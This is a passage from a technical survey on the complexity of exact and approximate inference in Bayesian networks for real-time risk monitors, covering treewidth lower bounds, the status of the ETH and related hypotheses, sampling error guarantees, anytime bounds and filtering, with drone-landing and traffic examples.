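The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that every constraint on a pair of variables holds. Dániel Marx had proved a lower bound of this form for that problem in 2007. Kwisthout and colleagues convert each constraint problem into a Bayesian network with almost the same treewidth. The network resembles the one for a 3SAT formula, with constraint nodes in place of clause nodes, but its variables can have any number of values, and its AND nodes follow a tree decomposition of the rest of the network rather than a simple chain. Each bag in the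 decomposition has one AND node, whose parents are the constraint nodes in that bag and the AND nodes of the bags directly below it.

The top AND node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when the constraint problem has a solution. Linking the constraints in an arbitrary order, or through a balanced tree of AND nodes, could raise the treewidth sharply. If the AND nodes follow the decomposition, each bag gains only its own AND node and those of the bags directly below it, of which there are at most two, so the treewidth rises by at most three. In the paper's worked example, a problem with four variables of three values each has a decomposition of width 2, and the finished network has one of width 5.

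The theorem restricts only the power to which ‖B‖ is raised, because the function f can be arbitrarily large. With yes-or-no variables, the junction-tree method takes about n × 2^(w+1) steps, which is already a function of the graph times the size of the network. The bound therefore constrains the running time only when the number of values per variable can grow. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009), an earlier version of the work, lists this among its assumptions. The number of values can grow for a vehicle's position on an ever finer map, but not for a sensor that either works or has failed.

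The logarithm also leaves a gap between the bound and the junction-tree method. At treewidth 30, w / log w is about 6 using base-2 logarithms, while the junction-tree method has an exponent of 31. The bound is asymptotic, so neither figure predicts the running time on a particular network.

The theorem concerns algorithms that accept arbitrary networks. Kwisthout and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an algorithm could exploit special structure, such as a particular arrangement of arrows or a moralised graph that can be drawn without crossing lines.

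### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, these algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula with n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithms count solutions instead of finding just one, so they also give the exact probability of the output in the networks built from 3SAT formulas.

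The new bound does not make monitors faster. It is asymptotic and, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out, implies nothing about any particular input size. But the 2010 theorem no longer gives a lower bound on its own, because it shows that a fast inference algorithm would imply a result that is now known to be true anyway. The treewidth-preserving reduction is still valid and can transfer hardness from other assumptions.

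One candidate, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), is older than the ETH. Stearns and Hunt proposed it in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above zero. SH allows a speedup like the one found in October, but not a running time of 2^(L^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on the ETH also hold under SH, with slightly smaller exponents. Their method also applies to the networks built from 3SAT formulas. The number of nodes in such a network is proportional to the length of the formula, and treewidth is always smaller than the number of nodes. Inference in time 2^O(w^(1−ε)) times a polynomial would therefore contradict SH, even for yes-or-no variables.

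Other assumptions concern cliques, which are sets of vertices all joined to one another. Under the standard conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices in time F(k) × n^c, where the constant c does not depend on k. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, convert the clique problem into a small Bayesian network. Each of k variables picks a vertex at random, and further nodes check that every two chosen vertices are joined. The number of variables depends only on k, while the number of values grows with the graph. So even a network with few variables can be hard if each has many values. For example, ten vehicles with a thousand possible positions each have 10^30 joint positions.

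A sharper result follows from a hypothesis that Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, attributes to Stefan Szeider. The hypothesis is that, in graphs whose vertices form a k-by-k grid, finding a clique with one vertex from each row takes more than 2^o(k log k) time. Molter reports that this would rule out finding k-vertex cliques in time F(k) × n^o(k). Written as a constraint problem, this search has treewidth k − 1, so the reduction of Kwisthout and colleagues turns it into a network of treewidth at most k + 2. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent of ‖B‖ must therefore grow at least in proportion to w, without the logarithm in the 2010 theorem.

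For yes-or-no variables, the lower bound closest to the junction-tree method's running time rests on a conjecture called tw-SETH. It states that no algorithm solves SAT in time (2 − ε)^w times a polynomial, where w is the treewidth of the formula's graph. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) shows that tw-SETH holds if, as conjectured, it is hard to choose one number from each of k lists so that they add up to zero. This result gives tw-SETH support that does not depend on the original SETH, a stronger conjecture about SAT. The October algorithms also refuted SETH, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) still assumes tw-SETH.

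| Assumption | Status | Running times it excludes for inference on arbitrary networks |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Refuted in October 2026 | None |
| SH | Open | 2^O(w^(1−ε)) × polynomial, even with yes-or-no variables |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Open | f(w) × ‖B‖^c for a constant c, if variables can have any number of values |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | Open | f(w) × ‖B‖^o(w), if variables can have any number of values |
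| tw-SETH | Open | (2 − ε)^w × polynomial, even with yes-or-no variables |

If tw-SETH holds, the factor of two per unit of treewidth in the table of running times is essentially the best a general method can achieve. The refutation of the ETH is still a reason for some caution about the remaining conjectures.

### Looking for an easy graph of high treewidth

A designer would need only one family of graphs that can describe traffic and on which inference stays fast as treewidth grows. Chandrasekaran and colleagues investigated whether such a family exists.

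One result covers undirected models with yes-or-no variables, in which each variable and each line between variables has a table of non-negative numbers. The probability of a complete assignment is proportional to the product of the matching entries. The result is that for every sequence of graphs with growing treewidth, there are tables for which inference takes more than polynomial time in the treewidth.

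The proof relies on minors. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting vertices or lines, or merging two joined vertices into one. Tables can imitate each of these operations. A table that forces two neighbouring variables to be equal merges them, and a table full of ones removes a line. Inference on a graph is therefore at least as hard as on any of its minors. The argument then runs in three steps:

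1. Inference is NP-hard on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines.
2. Every planar graph is a minor of a grid that is not much larger.
3. Every graph of high enough treewidth has a large grid as a minor.

A fast algorithm for any family of graphs with growing treewidth would thus solve the hard planar problems too.

In 2008 the third step depended on an unproved assumption that a treewidth polynomial in g is enough to guarantee a g-by-g grid, because the best bound then known was exponential in a power of g. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013), in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, proved the assumption with a bound of about g^98, and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*, has since reduced the exponent to 6. The main result now depends only on the assumption that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, and the refutation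 of the ETH does not affect that assumption.

The result is general, but the explicit lower bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues derived from the ETH is weak. The bound is 2 to a power proportional to w^(1/(2r)), where w is the treewidth and r is the exponent in the grid theorem. With r = 6 and a treewidth of 100, w^(1/(2r)) is only about 1.5. Even before the refutation, this bound could not have shown that any realistic network would miss a deadline.

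The result also has two limitations. First, it requires the algorithm to handle every choice of tables, so a model with favourable tables may be easy despite its graph, and some such models compile into circuits that stay small at high treewidth. Second, it concerns undirected models. The tables of a Bayesian network must contain probabilities that add up to one, so they cannot always reproduce the tables in the proof. For example, the probability of a node without parents, given no evidence, can be read directly from its table, however complex the rest of the network is.

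### Memory

At treewidth 30, a single table takes 17 GB, which may be more memory than a drone's computer has. A program can save memory by listing assignments one at a time, but it then takes time exponential in the number of hidden variables.

Bodlaender and colleagues give evidence that this trade-off is unavoidable. They consider a program that samples a network's variables one at a time and can move a value out of working memory once it has sampled all of that variable's children. Their measure k is the number of values the program has to hold at once. It corresponds to pathwidth, the version of treewidth in which the bags must form a path. They conclude that if a 2018 conjecture by Pilipczuk and Wrochna holds, no deterministic algorithm can both run in time ‖B‖^g(k) and use only f(k) × ‖B‖^c memory, with c constant. The same limit applies to treewidth, which is never larger than pathwidth.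 A general method that keeps the speed of junction trees and avoids their large tables is therefore unlikely.

### Finding a good decomposition

The efficiency of the junction-tree method depends on its decomposition. Each unit of width above the minimum doubles the largest table for yes-or-no variables and quadruples it for variables with four values. Finding the best decomposition is NP-hard, and Brunner and colleagues list it among the problems that can't be solved much faster than exponential time if SH holds.

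For any fixed width, an algorithm can find a decomposition of that width, or determine that none exists, in time linear in the size of the graph. Kwisthout and Bodlaender call this algorithm impractical because its constant factors are very large, but they note that efficient heuristics exist, as do exact algorithms for small widths. One simple heuristic repeatedly eliminates the variable with the fewest neighbours.

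If the network never changes, the designer can search for a decomposition for days before deployment. A network that a program generates from a template changes with the scene, so the monitor has to find a decomposition within its latency limit. The decomposition determines the size of every table, so the monitor can estimate the running time before inference starts and switch to a fallback immediately if the scene is too complex.

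### Learning a network of bounded treewidth

The designer can also limit treewidth when learning the network from data. For treewidth 1, a method that Chow and Liu published in 1968 easily finds the network that fits the data best. It measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other and keeps the tree with the greatest total dependence. For any fixed limit of two or more, finding the best-fitting network is NP-hard, so learning programs for large networks rely on heuristics. Learning happens before deployment, so it does not add to the monitor's latency.

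A tree approximation fits less well than the full network, and the average fit can hide how much this affects the risk estimate. The landing drone's network has treewidth 2. With enough data from it, the Chow–Liu method would keep the links between fog and detector, detector and person, and person and harm. Over many cases, the geometric mean of the probabilities this tree assigns is only about 1 per cent lower than the full network's. When the detector raises no alarm, both models give a risk of 0.0029.

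Then the visibility sensor reports fog. In the full network, the risk rises to 0.0078, above the threshold of 0.005. In the tree, fog is connected to the person only through the detector, whose output is already known, so the risk stays at 0.0029 and the drone lands. This error barely affects the average fit because fog and a person in the landing zone occur together in only 1 per cent of cases. A designer who limits treewidth should therefore compare the simplified model with the full one on the dangerous cases. This can be done before deployment, even if the full model is too slow to use in flight.

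## Approximate answers and their guarantees under a deadline

Few monitors need the exact risk. The landing drone's risk was 0.0029 when its person detector raised no alarm, and 0.0078 once the visibility sensor had also reported fog. An estimate within a factor of 1.5 of either figure falls on the correct side of the 0.005 threshold. But when a network's treewidth is too high for exact inference, guaranteeing even a very rough estimate can also be intractable, depending on how the designer measures the error and whether the query involves evidence.

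### Absolute and relative error

Let p be the true probability. An estimate has absolute error at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε. It has relative error at most ε if it lies between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). An absolute error of 0.01 would be useless for the drone, because it would allow an estimate of zero with or without fog. Relative error matters more for rarer harms. For a risk of one in a million, an absolute error of 0.001 allows any estimate from zero to a thousand times the true value.

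Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, collects the results for each case:

| | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Sampling achieves any fixed error in polynomial time | NP-hard for any fixed error |
| With evidence | NP-hard for any fixed error below 1/2 | NP-hard for any fixed error |

The relative-error result for queries without evidence follows from Cooper's proof, in which the output has probability zero exactly when the formula has no solution. An estimate with bounded relative error is zero if the true value is zero and positive otherwise, so checking whether it is zero solves SAT.

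In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing an absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard for queries with evidence, even with a single observed variable and at most three parents per node. An error of 1/2 is worthless because a program that always outputs 0.5 achieves it.

A small addition to Cooper's network shows why. For a formula with n variables, add a glitch node that is true with probability 1/4ⁿ, and an alarm node that is true if either the output or the glitch is true. Now suppose the alarm is on, and ask how likely it is that the output is true:

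- If the formula has no solution, only the glitch can have set off the alarm, so the probability is 0.
- If the formula has a solution, the output is true with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. That is 2ⁿ times the probability of the glitch, so the answer is almost 1. With 20 variables it is above 0.999999.

An estimate with an error below 1/2 is enough to tell these two cases apart. The evidence makes this difficult. Before the alarm goes off, both explanations may be so improbable that zero is a good enough estimate of either one's probability, but once it has gone off, one of them must be true, so zero is no longer good enough for both.

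Randomised algorithms don't avoid the problem. As Huggins explains, a polynomial-time algorithm that met either kind of error bound with high probability would put every NP problem in RP, a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms. Theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

Roth showed that approximation can be hard even when the probability is obviously above zero. For most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied, approximating the number of solutions is intractable. The junction model helps show why. Its outcome is safe if no two vehicles that fail to give way have crossing paths. Suppose each vehicle is replaced with k copies that cross the same paths as the original but not one another's. A group of m original vehicles whose paths don't cross then accounts for about 2^(km) safe outcomes, so for large k the largest such group dominates the total. Even a rough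 estimate of the total would be enough to find the size of this group, which is NP-hard.

### Sampling without evidence

Forward sampling draws a value for every variable, parents before children, and records whether harm occurs. The estimate is the fraction of samples with harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples that guarantees an absolute error of at most ε, except with probability δ, is

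N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error within 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.6 million samples. *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) bases its bounds on Chebyshev's inequality, which is cruder and would require up to 25 million.

The number of samples needed does not depend on treewidth or the size of the network, although each sample takes longer in a larger network. At a billion steps a second, a program can draw about ten million samples a second from a network of 100 variables. The 2.6 million samples then take 0.26 seconds, which is too long for a latency budget of 100 milliseconds. Allowing an error of 0.002 reduces the time to 66 milliseconds, which is within the budget. Samples are independent, so several processors can share the work.

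A confidence of 99 per cent is low for a monitor that answers ten times a second, since it allows an error outside the bound every ten seconds on average. The number of samples, N, grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the probability of such an error, so reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion only about quadruples N.

Guaranteeing a bound on absolute error becomes hard again when the bound must be exponentially small. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that estimating the number of solutions of a formula with n variables to within 2^(n/2 − 2) is as hard as counting them exactly. The proof joins a formula to a copy of itself with fresh variables, which squares the number of solutions. Rounding the square root of the estimate then removes the small error and gives the exact count for the original formula.

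For relative error, the number of samples depends on the risk itself. The zero-one estimator theorem, as Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, state it, gives

N = 4 / (p × ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For a risk of one in a million, a relative error of 10 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the theorem gives about 2.1 billion samples, which would take three and a half minutes to draw at the rate assumed above. The theorem is somewhat conservative, but the usual normal approximation still gives 660 million. In 100 milliseconds the program can draw only a million samples. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains any harm, in which case the estimate is zero.

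The formula also requires p, the quantity being estimated. Dagum and Chavez note that a program can substitute a lower bound on p, but the best bound it can easily compute is often exponentially small. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (Pradhan and Dagum, 2013) gives a stopping rule that avoids this problem. Sampling continues until the number of harmful samples reaches a fixed total, which is about 1,675 for 10 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence. Before its detector reports, the landing drone has a risk of about 0.016, so the rule would need about 105,000 samples. The rule adapts the number of samples to the risk but does not limit the running time, so a deadline may arrive before sampling ends.

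Some rare risks are much easier to estimate. Roth's result concerns the probability that the junction is safe. A method due to Richard Karp and Michael Luby quickly approximates the probability that it is unsafe:

1. List the crossings and add up the probabilities that each one, taken alone, is unsafe.
2. Pick a crossing in proportion to its probability. Make both of its vehicles fail to give way and draw the behaviour of the others at random.
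3. Count the draw only if no crossing earlier in the list is also unsafe.

The estimated risk is the fraction of draws counted times the sum from step 1. With four crossings, the fraction is at least a quarter, however rare collisions are. If each vehicle fails to give way with probability 0.001, the risk is about four in a million, and this method needs at most about 8,500 draws for a relative error of 10 per cent, while forward sampling needs about 530 million. The method works because the designer can list the ways harm can occur, compute the probability of each and sample the rest of the scene accordingly. Evidence that links the vehicles can make it hard to compute the probabilities and sample the scene.

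### Sampling with evidence

Given evidence, the risk is the probability of harm together with the evidence, divided by the probability of the evidence. If the estimates of both probabilities have small relative errors, so does their ratio, but small absolute errors do not guarantee an accurate ratio. For example, if the evidence has probability 0.0005 and both estimates may be off by 0.001, the estimated risk could be anything from 0 to 1.

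Rejection sampling runs forward sampling and discards every sample that does not match the evidence. For the drone, 92 per cent of samples have no detector alarm, but only 17.5 per cent have both fog and no alarm. With twenty sensor readings that each have probability 0.5, about one sample in a million is kept. Keeping 2.6 million samples would then require 2.8 trillion draws, which would take about three days.

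Likelihood weighting discards no samples. It fixes the evidence variables at their observed values, draws the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the evidence given the values of the evidence variables' parents. It works well for evidence about a variable without parents, such as fog, because every sample gets the same weight, but it works badly if the evidence is improbable given most samples.

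Suppose the air is clear and the drone's detector raises an alarm. A person is present in only 5 per cent of samples, but each of these has a weight of 0.95, while the others have 0.02. The samples with a person carry 71 per cent of the total weight. By a standard measure called effective sample size, 1,000 weighted samples are only about as informative as 97 ordinary ones. If the drone watches ten such zones at once and all ten detectors raise an alarm, even a billion weighted samples are less informative than one ordinary sample. These zones are independent, so a program could handle them separately, but it cannot when shared causes link the sensors.

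Gibbs sampling, which Chavez and Cooper call straight simulation, also keeps the evidence fixed. It starts from an arbitrary assignment and repeatedly redraws one hidden variable given the current values of the rest. Consecutive samples are therefore not independent, and near-certain relations between variables slow the process down. Suppose a hidden fault signal and its backup copy agree with probability 0.9999. Redrawing either signal given the other changes its value only about once in 10,000 tries. If the sampler starts with both signals off, it may not reach the state where both are on before the monitor's deadline. If the copy is perfect, it can never move between those two states. Chavez and Cooper report that the number of trials needed grows without bound as the network's probabilities approach 0 and 1.

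### Networks without extreme probabilities

Sampling with evidence does have a guarantee if the network's probabilities are not too extreme. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) describes the first algorithm that is provably fast on such networks, a variant of likelihood weighting called the bounded-variance algorithm. It fixes the harm variable at "harm", along with the evidence, and scores each sample by the probability of harm given the values of the harm variable's parents, so the estimate doesn't depend on harm occurring by chance in a sample.

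The condition uses a number called the local variance bound, B. For each value of a variable, divide the largest probability that the variable's table gives that value by the smallest. B is the largest of these ratios. Pradhan and Dagum point out that B needs to cover only the observed and queried variables. If there are k of these, the number of samples is at most

4 × Bᵏ / ε² × ln(2/δ)

Polynomial time is therefore guaranteed if B grows at most polynomially with the size of the network and k stays below a fixed limit. The limit on k matters because, according to Kwisthout, approximation to any absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard for every B above 1 when evidence is unlimited.

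In the drone's network, harm has probability 0.3 with a person present and 0.001 without, so B is 300. With one observation and one query, the formula gives 190 million samples for a relative error of 10 per cent. In practice the algorithm uses a stopping rule and would finish after about 180,000 samples when the detector raises no alarm.

Small probabilities alone do not break the condition, as Huggins notes. If a part fails with probability 3 in a million when hot and 1 in a million when cold, B is only 3. About 6,400 samples then estimate its failure probability to within 10 per cent, compared with roughly a billion for forward sampling. The condition fails when a probability depends strongly on the variable's parents, which is common in safety models:

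- A rule that a collision is impossible unless two paths cross puts a zero in the table, which makes the ratio infinite.
- A detector that raises an alarm with probability 0.9999 when a person is there and 0.0001 otherwise has a ratio of about 10,000. Ten such detectors contribute a factor of 10⁴⁰. The better the sensors, the weaker the guarantee.
- A failure that is likely after a particular fault and almost impossible otherwise has a ratio in the millions.

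Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers formally satisfies the condition, but those numbers must be well below the risk the monitor must detect, so B stays large. Deterministic rules among hidden variables cause no problem if the tables of the observed and queried variables are noisy enough.

Pradhan and Dagum tested the algorithm in the 1990s on a medical network with 146 nodes, whose treewidth was small enough that they could also compute the exact answers. They generated 65 cases with 1 to 91 observations each and aimed for a relative error of 5 per cent. In more than a tenth of the cases, the evidence had a probability of around 10⁻⁸ or less.

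| | Likelihood weighting | Bounded variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of samples | 100,000 | 80,562 |
| Average relative error | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| Cases with more than 5% error | 73% | 11% |
| Average time on a 133 MHz processor | 41 seconds | 29 seconds |

In almost all of its misses, the bounded-variance algorithm hit the iteration limit before completing 30 per cent of the recommended number. The algorithm can report this, so a monitor could treat the estimate as unreliable. Likelihood weighting gave no such warning. At a billion steps a second, drawing 80,000 samples of 146 variables would take about 12 milliseconds.

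Dagum and Luby also derived a version that uses no randomness and so has no chance of failure. Its running time is 2^((log n)^d), where d grows with the depth of the network. This is less than exponential but far too slow to meet a deadline.

### A threshold with a margin

Chakraborty and colleagues show that allowing an occasional wrong decision does little by itself to make the computation easier, even for a monitor that only raises an alarm. Suppose a program decides, correctly with high probability, whether the number of solutions exceeds a given value. Binary search over that value then solves the exact counting problem with high probability.

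A gap between two thresholds helps. Suppose the monitor must raise an alarm at a risk of 0.005 or more and stay silent at 0.001 or less, but may do either in between. Chakraborty and colleagues solve this kind of problem with a SAT solver. They add random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires a random subset of the variables to contain an even or an odd number of true ones, which removes about half of the solutions. They choose the number of constraints so that at least one solution probably remains if the original count is at the upper threshold, and probably none remains if it is below a quarter of that threshold. The solver checks whether any solution is left, and repeating the test with new constraints makes an error unlikely.

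Related methods estimate the number of solutions to within a chosen factor and can handle formulas with almost a million variables. Both approaches need only a modest number of calls to the solver, but a single call can still take exponential time, so neither guarantees that the monitor will meet its deadline.

### Fast methods without an error bound

Loopy belief propagation is one of several popular methods that give up the guarantee in return for speed. It passes messages along the links of the network, as the junction-tree method does between bags, but ignores cycles. One round of messages is fast if each node has few parents. The result is exact on a network without cycles. On other networks, evidence can travel around a cycle and be counted again as if it were independent. The messages may never converge, and if they do, the resulting probabilities may be far off. The method still works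 well in many applications, including decoding error-correcting codes.

Variational methods search a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises giving probability to an impossible combination of states, but only mildly penalises leaving out a possible one. Suppose that, given the evidence, two pumps on a shared power supply have both failed with probability 0.1 and both work with probability 0.9. If the simpler family treats the pumps as independent, any uncertainty about them gives some probability to the impossible case where only one works. The best fit is therefore that both pumps certainly work, and the monitor reports a failure probability of zero. This error is dangerous in a risk monitor because the hazard is usually the less likely explanation.

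A designer can also train a neural network to output the posterior by sampling many scenes from the model, each with its sensor readings and outcome, and training the network to predict the outcome from the readings. A standard feedforward network performs the same number of operations for every input, so its running time is far more predictable than that of a sampler with a stopping rule. But a harm with probability one in a million appears only about ten times in ten million training scenes, so a network that always outputs zero has almost no average error. The designer can oversample dangerous scenes in training and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

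Testing can bound how often the trained network is wrong, but not how wrong it is on a particular input. If the network agrees with exact inference on all of 1,000 random scenes, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.3 per cent of scenes from the same distribution. The dangerous scenes could all be within that 0.3 per cent, so they need a separate test.

Chakraborty and colleagues exclude loopy belief propagation and truncated Gibbs-style sampling from their comparison because neither has an error bound. They consider such methods inappropriate for decisions such as diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is risky. In a monitor, a fast estimate that only adds alarms can at worst cause needless aborts, but one that cancels alarms can let a dangerous landing go ahead. Compiling the model into a smaller, approximate circuit raises the same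 concern.

### Approximate explanations

After an alarm, the monitor may need a likely explanation, such as which components have failed. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes four meanings of "approximately the best explanation", where MAP stands for marginal MAP:

| Approximation | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
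| By value | The explanation is nearly as probable as the best one |
| By structure | It agrees with the best one on most variables |
| By rank | It is among the m most probable |
| By expectation | It is probably the best one, with no guarantee otherwise |

All four are intractable in general. For structure, it is NP-hard to guarantee the correct value of even a single variable in the best explanation. The proof for rank adds a variable with m equally likely values that is connected to nothing else, and includes it in the explanation. The best explanation of the original variables then appears m times at the top of the ranking, once for each value, so any program that finds one of the top m has found the best.

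Kwisthout also showed that, if the ETH holds, the first three kinds of approximation require low treewidth. The proof converts constraint problems into each of these approximation problems while raising treewidth only slightly, so it can also carry over hardness results that rest on other assumptions.

Approximation by expectation can work at high treewidth if one explanation is much more probable than all others. Suppose that a monitor can sample from the posterior and the best explanation has probability 0.6. With about 230 samples, the best explanation will make up more than half of them with 99 per cent confidence. If its probability is one in a million, the monitor may not draw it even once. *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, by Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, proves that approximating the best explanation remains NP-hard even when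 all probabilities are bounded away from zero.

### Bounds that tighten until the deadline

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and improves that answer given more time. The most useful kind for a monitor returns lower and upper bounds that the exact risk is guaranteed to lie between. One way to get such bounds is to process the most probable combinations of hidden values first and make the worst-case assumption about the rest.

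In the drone example with no detector alarm, the four situations, from most to least probable, are clear air with nobody in the zone (prior 0.76), fog with nobody (0.19), clear air with a person (0.04), and fog with a person (0.01). Once the monitor has processed the first two, the remaining situations have a total prior of 0.05. It computes both bounds as if these situations fit the evidence perfectly, but never lead to harm for the lower bound and always do for the upper bound. It can tighten the upper bound because no entry in the harm table exceeds 0.3.

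| Situations processed | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound using the 0.3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.24 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.0049 |
| 4 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

With the tighter bound, the drone can land once the monitor has processed three situations instead of all four, because the risk is then certain to be below 0.005. Simple facts about the model can thus save a lot of computation. Monitors that track a state over time often drop improbable states in a similar way, but they get bounds only if they account for what they drop.

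Improbable evidence also makes these bounds loose. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, unprocessed situations with a total probability of one in a thousand could outweigh everything processed so far. The monitor then has to bound how probable the evidence is in the remaining situations, or process far more of them.

No method can guarantee a narrow interval on every network in polynomial time unless P equals NP. If an interval is narrower than 1 by a fixed margin, its midpoint approximates the true probability with an absolute error below 1/2, and Dagum and Luby proved that computing such an approximation is NP-hard. On some inputs, the bounds will still be close to 0 and 1 at the deadline.

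When the threshold lies between the bounds, the monitor can raise an alarm or continue computing. Dagum and Chavez suggest weighing the expected value of further computation against the harm from delay. A drone at high altitude has time to wait for tighter bounds, but close to the ground it should abort the landing if the upper bound is still above the threshold.

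## Tracking risk over time from noisy observations

A drone that descends for thirty seconds and reads its sensors ten times a second collects 300 sets of readings. Its risk estimate should use all of them, because ten seconds without a detector alarm are better evidence of an empty landing zone than a single reading. Reprocessing every past reading at each update would take longer as the readings accumulate. Filtering avoids this by keeping a probability distribution, called the belief, over the current hidden state and updating it whenever an observation arrives.

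The simplest model for filtering is a hidden Markov model. It consists of a list of states, the probability of starting in each, the probability of moving from each state to each state in one time step, and the probability of each observation in each state. The next state depends only on the current one, so a monitor that has computed the current belief can discard the old observations.

### One filtering step

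In the landing example of Junges and colleagues, a maintenance vehicle can be to the right of the runway, on it or to the left of it, and the plane approaches through three zones. Suppose the vehicle starts on the right. In the next step it stays there or drives onto the runway, each with probability 1/2. The plane's perception module then reports that the vehicle is on the runway. This report has probability 1/3 if the vehicle is still on the right and 3/4 if it really is on the runway. The update has two stages:

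- **Prediction.** The monitor applies the transition probabilities, which gives 1/2 for each position.
- **Conditioning.** It multiplies each result by the probability of the report, which gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Dividing both by their sum gives 4/13 and 9/13.

The probability that the vehicle is on the runway is now 9/13, or about 0.69. If the next report places the vehicle on the left, this probability falls to 0.0001, because the plane is by then close enough for the module to make few mistakes. In general,

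new belief(s′) ∝ Pr(observation | s′) × Σₛ belief(s) × Pr(s → s′)

The risk is the sum over all states of the belief in each state times the probability of harm from there.

With n states, a step takes at most about n² multiplications, however long the system has been running. At a billion multiplications a second, a step takes up to about a millisecond for 1,000 states and 100 milliseconds for 10,000. Steps are faster in most models because each state has few possible transitions. One of the landing models that Junges and colleagues tested has 41,820 states but only about seven transitions per state.

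### How the belief outgrows the model

A dynamic Bayesian network describes the state with several variables, so designers don't have to write down 41,820 states by hand. A variable's parents can belong to the previous or current time step, and the same probability tables apply at every step.

In a model of a single lane, each of fifty vehicles is either braking or not. Whether a vehicle brakes depends on whether it and the vehicle ahead were braking one step earlier. Fewer than 200 numbers describe this model. If the vehicles start out independent, neighbouring vehicles are correlated after one step, because the earlier state of the one in front influenced both. After t steps, any two vehicles up to t places apart share some earlier influence. At ten steps a second, all fifty are correlated within five seconds.

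Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show a small network in which every variable is correlated with every other by the third time step, although each has few parents. Observations make the correlations spread faster. Splitting a distribution into smaller tables requires some conditional independence, and none remains here, so an exact belief for the fifty vehicles needs 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 9 petabytes at eight bytes each. In terms of treewidth, adding time turns the lane into a grid fifty vehicles wide and as long as the run.

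Exact tracking is feasible for some systems. If the system consists of parts that never interact, the monitor can keep a separate belief for each. If all quantities are continuous, change linearly and have Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter represents the exact belief by its means and covariances, which take 1,325 numbers for fifty quantities. Adding yes-or-no variables, such as whether a sensor has failed, usually makes the exact belief too large to track, because it becomes a mixture of Gaussians whose number of components grows exponentially over time.

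### Projecting the belief onto smaller parts

Boyen and Koller's method simplifies the belief after every step. The designer first divides the variables into clusters. At each step, the monitor performs ordinary filtering, computes the distribution of each cluster separately, and uses the product as its new belief. Among beliefs that treat the clusters as independent, this product is the closest to the belief before simplification. With each vehicle in its own cluster, the belief about the lane needs 100 numbers.

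This projection discards correlations between clusters, and a risk estimate may depend on them. Suppose two trucks in a convoy always brake together, with probability 0.01. If they are in separate clusters, the projected probability that both brake is 0.0001, a hundred times too low. Putting both trucks in one cluster avoids this error.

A monitor projects its belief thousands of times, so errors could accumulate. Boyen and Koller prove that they stay bounded if the system is random enough. They measure the distance from the true belief φ to the approximation ψ by relative entropy:

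D(φ‖ψ) = Σₛ φ(s) ln(φ(s) / ψ(s))

The proof uses the mixing rate, γ, which is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose a person in the drone's landing zone stays for another second with probability 0.9, and someone steps into an empty zone with probability 0.01. The next-state distributions over (occupied, empty) are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99), so γ is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11.

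Each transition multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − γ, and conditioning on an observation does not increase it on average. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε / γ

For the landing zone, the bound is about nine times the error of one projection, however long the drone flies. A fault that never clears and occurs with probability 0.001 per step has a mixing rate of only 0.001, so its bound is a hundred times looser.

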